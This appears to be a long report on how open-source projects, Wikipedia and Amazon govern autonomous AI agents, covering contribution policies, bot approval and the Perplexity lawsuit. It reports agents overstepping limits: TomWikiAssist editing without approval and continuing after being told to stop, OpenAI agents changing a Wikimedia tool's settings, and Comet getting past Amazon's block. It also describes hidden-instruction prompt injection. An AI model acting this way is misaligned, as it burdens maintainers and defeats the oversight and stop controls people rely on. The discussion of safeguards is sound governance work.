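LLVM has a procedure for contributions that seem to break its policy. A maintainer pastes in a standard reply that asks the contributor to justify the change and suggests making it smaller or more useful. If the discussion isn't making progress, the maintainer can label the contribution "extractive" so that other reviewers give it less priority. If the contributor still doesn't improve it, the maintainer asks the moderators to lock the conversation.

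Matplotlib goes further and may ban users or report them to GitHub. The wording of its policy has changed since the dispute with crabby-rathbun. The version that Jehudi (2026) quoted in February, when another project was voting on whether to copy it, allowed these sanctions against anyone who posted AI-generated content through a bot or agent. The current guide limits them to users who harm the project or its community through "irresponsible use of AI". Agents still may not participate directly, but an operator whose agent makes one harmless mistake now has a better argument against a ban.

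When someone reports an agent to GitHub, GitHub applies its own rules. As one participant in *I am concerned about LLM code in Python* understood it, GitHub does not object to agents as such but acts on complaints about abuse, such as a pattern of low-quality pull requests or excessive bandwidth use.

A written policy is useful even if few people read it beforehand. The SciPy developer who proposed adopting SymPy's text wanted something to point to when closing pull requests, so that he wouldn't have to write a new explanation each time.

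### The gap in SymPy's policy

SymPy's policy was meant for people using AI tools, and SciPy adapted its own policy from it. Both make "you" responsible for the code you submit and require "you" to understand it. An operator who lets an agent submit code unread breaks these rules, so SymPy's policy applied at least in part to crabby-rathbun. SymPy's contributors flagged the pull request, and the project rejected it.

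The rule was hard to apply. To show that no person understood the code, a maintainer would have to find the person behind the account and question them. The agent could answer technical questions itself, so the maintainer might wrongly conclude that a person understood the code. An agent that checked the policy before submitting would also have found no instruction to stop. Under an explicit ban, the maintainer only has to show that an agent submitted the pull request, which crabby-rathbun's website disclosed.

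Manita's proposed amendment to SymPy's policy would have restricted autonomous agents and added a box to the pull request form for contributors to confirm human verification. SymPy did not merge it, but SciPy's own version of the policy includes a section that prohibits an agent from writing code and submitting it autonomously. NumPy copied that section, and silx follows NumPy's policy. A project choosing a policy to copy would therefore do better with SciPy's version than with SymPy's policy of early 2026.

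### The burden on reviewers

Most of these rules exist because reviewers have too little time. In *agentic smack down*, Fuqua quotes Matplotlib's Tim Hoffmann: "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* attributes the policy to a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025. LLVM's "golden rule" is that a contribution must be worth at least as much to the project as the effort of reviewing it. LLVM calls work that fails this test an "extractive contribution", a term from the writer Nadia Eghbal.

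SymPy is an example of a project whose reviewers have fallen behind. In June 2026 Ernest Ryu, a mathematics professor at UCLA, told the project that he and his students had found many bugs with OpenAI's Codex and had verified each one themselves. In the replies (Ryu 2026, *AI-assisted SymPy audit*), Jason Moore, who had drafted SymPy's AI policy, mentioned that the project already had 4,690 open issues. Oscar Benjamin wrote that people were opening more AI pull requests than reviewers could manage, that he skipped most new ones immediately, and that most no longer received a single comment. As a result, newcomers who write their own code don't get reviewed either.

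The curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, has had the same problem with security reports. It used to pay people through HackerOne for finding vulnerabilities, but its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments on 1 February 2026. According to Manita and Amari, he cited about eight times the normal number of reports, none of which proved to be real vulnerabilities, whereas more than 15% had in the past.

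Coclaw recounts that curl first moved its reporting to GitHub, but this worked badly, and it returned to HackerOne in March without restoring the payments. By April, Stenberg (2026) was describing more reports than before, and of much higher quality, in *High-Quality Chaos*. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, 15–16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, although nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance.

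When someone asked what curl had done to cause this, Stenberg replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the payments may also have helped, since it removed the financial incentive to submit guesses. But in a poll he ran, developers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend, which ending curl's payments cannot explain.

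Better reports did not reduce Stenberg's workload. In a post that Willison quoted in *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote in May that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. The reports were long and detailed, he was working more than ever, and his wife had become concerned about his hours. On 12 June, in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026), he counted eighteen vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, up from thirteen a week earlier. False reports take time to reject, but real ones take more work because maintainers also have to fix the vulnerability and announce it. If pull requests follow the same course, better agents will make individual contributions more valuable but still leave maintainers with more work than they can do.

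### A set of rules for agents to read

Manita and Amari found no policy with a mechanism for limiting this workload, such as a cap on submissions or automatic sorting. In July 2026, Gao and colleagues proposed making contributors and their agents do more of the preparation. Many of the 50 GitHub repositories they had examined had instructions to help agents write code, but none had a single, project-wide set of rules for checking the agents' output.

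The proposed Agent Governance Manifest is a file stored in the repository in two versions, one for people and one with structured fields for software. The fields cover the risk level of each part of the project, the evidence a contributor must supply, how agents may be used, who must accept responsibility, and the conditions a change must meet before review or merging. In the prototype, documentation is low risk, tests are medium, the program's core logic is high, and login code or files that control automation are critical. Each project can set its own risk levels.

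An agent would use the manifest as follows:

1. The agent finds the manifest, perhaps through a link in AGENTS.md, a file where many projects keep instructions for coding agents.
2. It compares the files it has changed with the risk levels and looks up the evidence the project requires.
3. It drafts a package that can include a summary, test results, known limitations and a list of anything missing.
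4. It stops so that its operator can correct the package and, for riskier changes, confirm that they accept responsibility.
5. A maintainer compares the package with the manifest, possibly with the help of another AI tool, and decides what to do with the change.

The calendar fix would probably count as core logic, so a project could require the developer to confirm that she had inspected it. She would not have to publish her prompts or the agent's reasoning.

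Gao and colleagues tested the two halves of this process separately. First, 15 people, each working with an AI reviewer, assessed five sample changes, some with the manifest's materials and the others with an ordinary pull request. They identified the exact risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest and 15 of 37 without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the support they received at 6.14 with the manifest and 3.27 without it. Then another 15 people prepared 45 packages with their agents. All 45 gave the correct risk and responsibility information, and 41 also passed a strict check of their structure.

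The first result is less impressive than it looks because participants with the manifest could read a summary of the risk in its materials, while the others had to work it out. The test shows that reviewers and their tools can find this information when someone provides it, but not that they make better decisions or finish sooner. Only six of the 15 reviewers had contributed to open source even occasionally, and nobody tried the system on a busy project with uncooperative contributors.

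The manifest also relies on cooperation, since an agent can ignore it or fill in the confirmation without asking anyone. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a project that wants protection against false declarations would need something more, such as signatures or checks by the platform. The manifest would mainly help operators who want to follow the rules but don't know what a project expects.

### What GitHub can enforce

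GitHub can enforce temporary limits on who may interact with a project, even if an agent never reads the project's policy, but these limits don't distinguish agents from people. If a project allowed only earlier contributors, it would block new agent accounts and every human newcomer, including the beginners for whom it reserves easy issues.

A limit on volume would do less damage. Matplotlib asks first-time contributors to wait until the project has merged or closed their first pull request before they open another. This hardly affects a person who is learning, but it would stop an agent from opening twenty at once. Matplotlib relies on contributors to follow this guidance. If GitHub let projects enforce the same limit automatically, maintainers wouldn't need to decide which contributors were agents. An operator could still get around the limit with several accounts, or spread the agent's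 work over many projects, as crabby-rathbun did.

Projects have much finer control over agents they run themselves. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent's own job is read-only by default, and a separate job with narrow permissions makes any changes, according to InfoQ. Suppose a project uses an agent to sort new issues, and a stranger writes an issue with hidden instructions to change the code. The agent might try to obey, but its job has no permission to change anything, and the second job might only be able to add a label. How well this protects a project depends on how its maintainers set up each workflow.

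### Should projects judge the code or the contributor?

Crabby-rathbun complained that matplotlib had rejected a contribution because of who made it. Many human developers also think projects should judge contributions only by the work. Python's guidelines let maintainers close unproductive pull requests "regardless of whether AI tools were used or not", and block people who keep opening them. Linebender, a group of graphics projects, asks contributors to disclose AI use in advance but declines to ban agents because they can produce high-quality code.

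There is a good case for this position. A correct fix helps users no matter who wrote it, and curl would have missed real vulnerabilities if it had refused every report that involved AI. Maintainers can't reliably detect undeclared agents, so a ban mostly affects honest operators. Projects also received poor contributions before AI. In Jake's *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, a SciPy developer suggested barring first-time contributors from submitting AI-written code, and someone replied that the problem was low effort, whether from a beginner or a veteran, with or without AI. Jehudi objected to matplotlib's ban because a person who isn't fluent in English might write the code and reasonably want an agent to prepare and submit the pull request.

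The opposing argument is that maintainers have to review code before they know whether it is any good. Careless human work often looks careless, so reviewers can reject it quickly. Linebender concedes in its own policy, however, that language models are good at imitating contributors who have made a great effort, and that maintainers therefore feel pressure to give more feedback than the work deserves. Reviewing people's code can also bring a project long-term contributors. LLVM explains that maintainers used to review almost any change because sending one was a sign that the person might stay. Even someone whose first attempt was poor could become a colleague, and the project would know whom to ask when the code broke a year later.

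Judging contributors favours people the maintainers already know. Benjamin told Ryu that he was happier to review a pull request if someone else had reviewed it or vouched for it. That is a sensible way to use a few hours a week, but a talented newcomer without connections may never get a reply.

What projects allow agents to do should depend largely on how much work it takes to check the code. One of LLVM's examples of a good contribution is a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's changes to a program preserve its meaning. A reviewer who has such a proof needs to know much less about the author. Most pull requests come with nothing comparable, so it is reasonable to ask first whether a person has read the change and will take responsibility for it. As agents improve, bans will become harder to justify on the grounds that agents write bad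 code. The shortage of reviewers is a more lasting reason for a ban, but it is at least as good a reason to limit the volume of contributions instead.

LLVM has made one exception to its ban. Its project council approved a bot that uses language models to maintain the files for Bazel, a tool that builds software. The council could examine the bot's purpose and how much work it would likely create for reviewers before the bot started running. LLVM will judge any future exception individually, by whether it is useful or creates more work for maintainers.

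## Could agents be approved in advance, as Wikipedia approves bots?

LLVM's council approved its Bazel bot as a single exception to a ban. English Wikipedia has a standing procedure in which volunteers examine each bot before it may edit. On Wikipedia, a bot is a program that, once started, makes changes without further human decisions. Bots do much of the site's routine work. GCN (2020), a news site for state and local governments, reported that bots in nine main roles accounted for about 10% of all activity on Wikipedia, and up to 88% in areas such as Wikidata, a related database of structured facts.

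### From request to bot flag

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, in its version of May 2024, the Bot Approvals Group runs the process. Its members are volunteers with programming skills and long experience of the site, and they need the support of other editors to join. An application goes through these steps:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name. The account's user page must prominently identify the operator's own account.
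2. The operator posts a public request that sets out exactly what the bot will do, how fast and how often it will run, and where other editors have agreed that they want the task done. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of similar work.
3. Other editors ask questions and comment.
4. A member of the group typically approves a short trial. The operator supervises the bot, reviews its edits and repairs any mistakes. The group can extend the trial if problems arise.
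5. The group approves or declines the task. It can skip the trial if the task is simple and uncontroversial, or if it is one that the group commonly refuses.
6. A bureaucrat, a volunteer who can change an account's rights, adds the bot flag. This lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes.

Fewer people notice a bot's edits once it has a bot flag, so it has to be checked before it gets one. Approval covers only the task in the request, and a completely new task usually needs separate approval. The editor Headbomb compares approval to a driving licence, which even good drivers need and which doesn't entitle anyone to speed.

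After approval, operators must still repair any damage that a malfunctioning bot causes and make sure that someone answers questions about the bot promptly and politely. These discussions must take place on Wikipedia or a linked wiki, because email can expose a person's identity and outside sites may require another registration. Operators can remain pseudonymous, and Wikipedia holds them responsible through accounts that other editors know and administrators can block.

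Any administrator may block an unapproved bot without discussing it first. If an approved bot malfunctions, editors should normally try its stop button, if it has one, and contact the operator before asking for a block.

Editors can contest the group's decisions on a public noticeboard for bots. An operator can appeal a refusal there, and someone who objects to an approved bot can ask for a re-examination. Either discussion can end with the bot gaining or losing approval, or with new conditions on how it runs. The group has no authority over operators, so complaints about an operator's conduct go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute process. A refused applicant can also apply again. According to Wikipedia's advice page *Not ready to be a bot operator*, a refusal does not count against later requests, and many respected operators have had one.

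### Why a general-purpose agent fits badly

A short trial is informative only if the bot's later edits resemble those in the trial. Most Wikipedia bots' edits do, because each bot has one job, such as fixing links or greeting newcomers. If a bot repairs a formatting error correctly on 100 varied pages, it will probably do so on the next thousand, and editors can check a sample of them.

Suppose instead that someone tells an agent to improve Wikipedia's coverage of AI safety. It might add sources, rewrite paragraphs and start new articles. If its trial consisted mainly of adding sources, the Bot Approvals Group would learn little about how well it writes articles. The operator could apply separately for each type of edit, but the agent would amount to a collection of ordinary bots. If the operator applied for everything at once, the group would not know what to test.

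Wikipedia's bot policy already restricts much simpler work. Unsupervised bots should not make context-dependent changes that would normally need human attention, such as correcting spelling or converting British English to American. A misspelled word may be part of a quotation or someone's name, and a programmer usually can't anticipate every such case. The policy allows exceptions if the operator can show that the bot will make no wrong changes, or if the community agrees to let the task run unsupervised. Bots that reverse vandalism can qualify even though they make mistakes, because editors have accepted a certain error rate.

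A language model is much better than older software at recognising quotations, where the original spelling should be kept, and this weakens the case against letting one correct spelling. ClueBot NG, an anti-vandalism bot from 2010, already uses machine learning, so the technology alone need not rule out approval. The difficulty is measuring errors when an agent writes new text. Editors can check a sample of the edits ClueBot NG reversed and count the ones that weren't vandalism. But a new paragraph can misread a source, omit an important objection or give a fringe view too much space, and reviewers may disagree about whether these are errors.

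An agent may also take instructions from people other than its operator. If a Wikipedia bot lets other editors direct its actions, the policy requires it to verify their identities reliably and disclose them publicly, unless it makes the edits through their own accounts. An agent that treats text on a web page as an instruction would defeat the purpose of this rule, since nobody could tell who had asked for the edit.

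The chat network Libera.Chat has taken a stricter approach. At its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026*, participants reaffirmed that the network should ban agent software that can theoretically "wander", citing agents that had caused trouble for their administrators. This approach requires no trials, but it excludes even well-behaved agents if their software could wander.

### Agents that edit at human speed

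A slow agent is still a bot under Wikipedia's policy, because the definition depends on whether a person makes the decisions. But several rules that would bring a bot to editors' attention depend on volume. A bot should not normally exceed twenty edits a minute without explicit approval. Large-scale page creation with automated tools also needs approval, and editors have informally taken "large-scale" to mean more than 25 or 50 pages. An agent that writes a few articles a week stays well below both limits, as TomWikiAssist did.

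By the time The Wikipedian reported on that case, editors had posted more than 140 comments since mid-February in a debate about agents. Some argued that the existing rule on "bot-like editing" was enough. That rule requires careless, high-volume editing to stop, whether a person or a program is doing it. Others replied that an agent can do harm at an ordinary pace. The rule lets administrators act once they have noticed a pattern, but it does little to help them notice a slow one.

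TomWikiAssist was easier to deal with because it had disclosed that it was an agent. *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the agent admitted it had not applied for bot approval and described not applying as a plausible reading of the rules. The administrator Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked it for editing autonomously without approval. In comments published by ForkLog, Lebleu later said that other agents have a reason to hide what they are, because disclosure would get them banned.

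### The March 2026 ban on AI-written text

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits both people and agents from using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. The previous guideline, which Willison (2025) quoted soon after its adoption on 24 November 2025, covered only new articles generated "from scratch". An agent could therefore have added AI-written paragraphs to existing articles without breaking that guideline.

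The ban has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. The first exception soon narrowed from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the wording that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted on 27 March. An agent working alone cannot use that exception, because it has no human draft to improve and no human reviewer.

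The vote was 40 to 2 according to IBTimes UK and Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, and 44 to 2 according to other reports. Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, had seen editors disagree over earlier proposals. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's own newspaper, quotes Lebleu's view that "cautious optimism" was turning to "genuine worry". TomWikiAssist's dispute happened at about the same time but, according to Beutler Ink, did not cause the ban. However, Lebleu explained that the guideline addresses problems with both people and AI agents, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

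The ban is hard to enforce because some people naturally write like a language model. The guideline therefore requires evidence beyond writing style before anyone imposes sanctions, and advises editors to consider whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content policies and what else the editor has done recently. This protects people from false accusations, but an undeclared agent with accurate sources and a modest editing record may also avoid sanctions, even if its prose looks suspicious.

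Each language edition of Wikipedia sets its own rules. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German edition banned AI-generated articles in February, with a majority of almost two-thirds. An operator who wants to run an agent on several editions can't assume that permission from one applies to the others.

The March guideline regulates text and does not license agents. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP in June that he did not consider AI trustworthy enough to edit directly, but that it could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss (*Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). In September, English Wikipedia switched on a warning for people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata into its visual editor, but an agent that submits edits through Wikipedia's programming interface would not see it.

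### An application for a citation-repair agent

The rules leave room for some maintenance work. Suppose an experienced editor wants an agent to repair citations whose links no longer work. The agent would look for an archived copy of the missing page, read it, and add the archive's address to the citation if the copy supports the sentence in the article. Because this last judgment depends on context, the operator would need other editors to accept a certain rate of mistakes, as they do for anti-vandalism bots. A useful application might contain the following terms:

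| Term | What the operator proposes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Add archived copies to dead citations; never change the article's sentences; leave out biographies of living people |
| Uncertain cases | List them in the bot's own user space for editors to decide |
| Speed | No more than two edits a minute |
| Trial | 500 edits to randomly chosen articles, with a person checking every one |
| Error threshold | Pass with no more than one unsuitable citation |
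| Stop control | A page where any registered editor can halt the agent |
| Re-approval | Pause after any change of model, instructions or tools until the agent passes a new test |

The trial has to be this large because serious errors may be rare. An agent that made mistakes in 1% of its edits would still have about a 60% chance of making none in a trial of 50 edits. In a trial of 500, the same agent would have about a 4% chance of making one mistake or fewer. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% would pass about 91% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the trial articles are typical of the rest. At two edits a minute around the clock, even an error rate of 0.1% would produce nearly three bad citations a day.

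Checking the edits would take about 25 hours if each needed three minutes. The operator should do most of this work, since the policy makes operators responsible for reviewing trial edits. Other editors could recheck a random sample. They would need a clear definition of an error. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, which reports lessons from a 2025 programme for new editors, describes spot checks that concentrated on whether citations were real. Here, reviewers would also need to check that the archived page supports the sentence, since a real page might not.

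A random sample may also miss unusual situations. Bri Frost of Cloud Range, quoted in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), recommends testing agents with vague or badly written prompts and seeing whether they try to get around restrictions. For this agent, reviewers could add a few archived pages with hidden instructions and some citations that need no change. They should run these tests outside live articles and exclude the results from the error rate.

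The stop control should work outside the model. Before each edit, an ordinary program would check the control page and submit nothing if an editor had switched the agent off, so the agent could not interpret the instruction or argue with it. Editors had no such control over TomWikiAssist, which kept posting after their second attempt to halt its model. The operator would also have to answer messages personally, because under the policy, operators should not reply from a bot's account.

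The last term in the table goes beyond the existing policy, under which operators can make small changes to a bot but should discuss larger ones first. Replacing a model can take one line of code, yet it may affect every judgment the agent makes. Approval of the old version remains good evidence about the operator's reliability, the demand for the task and the stop control, but is much weaker evidence about errors. A newer model may read sources better on average but be more likely to guess when an archived page is incomplete.

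The operator could retest a new model without repeating the whole trial. It could run the model on the 500 citations from the first trial, without saving any edits, and have people examine every case where its decision differed from the old model's. A smaller live trial on new articles would then check whether the model did well only on familiar cases. The operator would also need a model provider that offers fixed versions, because otherwise the model could change without anyone on Wikipedia knowing.

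### Approval in advance or sanctions afterwards?

Wikipedia lets people edit without this kind of permission and relies on others to correct them. Its essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which contributors put in enough effort that others don't have to clean up after them. Open entry admits useful newcomers whom a committee might reject, and nobody has to review applicants who would never have caused trouble. With agents, though, one operator can create a lot of cleanup work for others with very little effort. Approval in advance makes the operator do more of the work before anyone else has to.

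Approving bots in advance still takes up volunteers' time, even for narrow tasks. In February 2023, an editor asked the whole Wikipedia community to decide whether a bot should replace obsolete code for coloured text. The discussion, archived in *Village pump (policy)/Archive 179* (2023), was mainly about whether the code was "egregiously invalid" or the change was merely cosmetic. An agent that judged sources would raise harder questions.

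The approval group can itself become controversial. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) recounts that an editor tried to abolish the Bot Approvals Group in May 2007, calling it a "massive bureaucracy". The community kept it and tried letting anyone with suitable experience join. It ended that experiment in February 2008, after a self-nominated member rushed through approval of a bot that did not comply with the rules. Other editors may not support a group that is hard to join, but easy membership weakens the check that approval is supposed to provide.

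Delay matters little for fixing a dead link, which can wait a month, but a bot that removes vandalism prevents harm every day it runs. Long trials would be a particular problem for agents because a provider might replace the model before the group reached a decision. Wikipedia reduces the delay by allowing some work without approval. Operators may make a very small number of test edits in sandboxes, which are pages for experiments, and may automate their own user pages if this doesn't disrupt anything else. The citation agent could therefore start by publishing its suggestions in its operator's user space, where editors could judge its work before it changed an article.

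A more serious weakness is that operators can skip approval, and are then restrained only if editors catch them. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis without seeking approval. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, but it complained about the effort needed to investigate the activity and identify who was behind it.

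Bot approval would not have covered much of this activity even if OpenAI had applied. The requirement applies to logged actions such as edits and uploads, but the agents also made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages. The foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. OpenAI had not independently confirmed the connection but was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. Limits on automated reading have to work without an application, such as by slowing any source that sends too many requests.

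Approval makes evasion riskier if honest operators have a realistic way to get it, because administrators can then treat an undeclared agent as a deliberate violation and block it before arguing about the quality of its edits. If every application fails, operators gain nothing by coming forward, which is the problem Lebleu described. More operators would disclose their agents if Wikipedia approved suitable maintenance agents reasonably quickly and let other agents make suggestions outside articles.

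Open-source projects have less to gain from copying the whole procedure. A Wikipedia edit normally appears to readers at once, so a trial can replace the review of thousands of later edits. A pull request changes nothing until a maintainer accepts it, and an approved agent's code would still need review. Advance approval mainly helps a project decide which agents may take up reviewers' time, and a limit on open pull requests achieves much of that with less work. A trial is more worthwhile when a project wants to let an agent label issues or merge routine updates without a person checking each one.

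## May a platform shut out an agent that a user has authorised?

A pull request or a new encyclopedia article takes up other people's time, so maintainers and editors have reason to want a say over agents. A shopping agent mostly compares products, fills a basket and pays, which its user could do anyway. The user wants the agent to use their account, but the shop may not.

In the United States, a platform can usually shut out an agent even if a user has authorised it. It can prohibit agents in its terms of service, block the ones it detects and close the accounts of users who keep sending them. It is much less clear whether it can also successfully sue the agent's maker. Amazon has been testing this in a lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity since November 2025.

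### How Comet shops on Amazon

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does. If a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The user is the operator, and only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

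Amazon objected from the start. In a letter of 31 October 2025, it complained that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms, and had then changed course (Amazon, 2025). According to allegations reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered Comet's user-agent string to avoid the block.

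Amazon wanted that string to show when a shopper had switched the Assistant on. Amazon could then have blocked every such request, so Perplexity had a good reason not to cooperate. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

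Amazon brought its main claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information as a result. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon brought a second claim under a similar California law.

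### Whose permission counts?

According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions. On this view, a shopper who may open her order history may also have software open it for her. Amazon argues that she can't authorise software to enter Amazon's computers because that permission isn't hers to give.

Amazon had a helpful precedent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable because it kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had consented. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then goes to the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank doesn't have to let him in just because the friend gave him permission to open the box.

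Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco accepted this kind of argument on 9 March 2026, although she had indicated it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, her preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, barred Perplexity from sending agents into Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy data it had obtained that way. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal.

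On 4 August the appeals court set the injunction aside. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for all three judges, and his reasoning concerns access rather than permission:

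1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that gains access.
2. Access means entering a computer system. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions to the Assistant, but this alone did not take it into Amazon's servers.
3. The shopper therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.
4. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might also have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

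For the technical point, Smith quoted the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group had filed jointly with Mozilla and others. He distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court in that case had assumed, without discussion, that the company accessed Facebook.

The judges had no reason to decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, since it had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a user's permission is enough. It also does little to help someone whose account a platform has closed, because if the user is the one who gains access, a banned user who sends in an agent may lack authorisation.

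The result depends heavily on where the software runs. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own machines and changed nothing else, the shopper might notice no difference, but Perplexity's computers would contact Amazon's directly, and the main factual basis for the ruling would be gone. The judges acknowledged that different facts could change the answer. They also declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions under other law, such as in a tort claim by an injured person.

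This restraint was sensible in a case about a 1980s hacking law, but it frustrated those who wanted a general answer. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, complained of "profound uncertainty" about when the company running an agentic tool is responsible for the tool's actions. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes only potential protection for developers.

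### Where the case stands

Amazon asked the court to rehear the appeal, arguing that website owners are entitled to set the terms on which agents enter their systems and are best placed to guard against the dangers (MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The lawsuit continued in San Francisco, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Perplexity asked for a dismissal. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed some claims but allowed those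 about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

### Muse and the limits of terms of service

Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon soon used those terms against another company, Meta. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, on 8 September 2026, and Amazon began blocking it on the evening of 20 September. Shoppers saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use, which Amazon's customers had agreed to.

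Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. The two statements can both be true, because a system can store a password without showing it to the model. But Meta would still hold the password, and it has no agreement with Amazon covering that.

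Amazon had no simple way to refuse Muse by name. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt that lists programs and the pages they should not visit. In September, Amazon used its file to ask 99 named agents to stay out of the whole site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. But Meta had published no name for Muse that Amazon could add, and had said that Muse's browsing would appear as the user's own activity. Programs can also ignore robots.txt, since it is only a request.

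Another weakness of the Conditions of Use, which Search Engine Journal also points out, is that they bind the shopper and not Meta. Amazon objects to Meta's conduct, but the person it can most easily penalise is a customer who wants to spend money. To use the contract against Meta, Amazon might argue that Meta deliberately induces shoppers to break an agreement it knows about, which can itself be a legal wrong. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse and Meta declined, which would help to prove that Meta knew about the agreement. Amazon would still have to prove a loss.

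California also lets computer owners sue over unwanted traffic, but since a 2003 case about emails to Intel's staff, they have had to show that the traffic damaged or impaired their system. A platform would probably find this easier to show for a large volume of automated requests than for one shopper's agent buying batteries.

Muse might be more exposed than Comet to a hacking claim. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports that Muse works on a virtual machine with its own browser. Comet's browser runs on the shopper's computer. If Meta runs Muse's virtual machine, it can't simply repeat Perplexity's argument that its servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon declined to comment on possible legal action.

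### Who agrees when an agent clicks "accept"?

Amazon's message to Muse users relies on an agreement the shoppers themselves made when they opened their accounts. The situation is more complicated when the agent opens the account, or accepts new terms while its user is away.

In the United States, a federal law from 2000 and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, let a program form a contract for someone even if no human looks at the terms. The federal law requires that the program's action be legally attributable to that person. Legislators had ordering systems with fixed rules in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover an agent built on a language model.

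This reduces the doubt about operators who never see a sign-up page. An operator who tells her agent to register wherever it needs to has probably agreed to the terms it accepts, at least the ordinary ones. It is less certain that she has agreed if she told it not to open accounts and it opened one anyway. She would argue that the click was not hers. The platform would reply that it couldn't see her instructions, and that she chose the software and gave it her email address. The platform has the better argument if it had no sign that a program was clicking, but its argument is weaker if it knew and allowed the registration.

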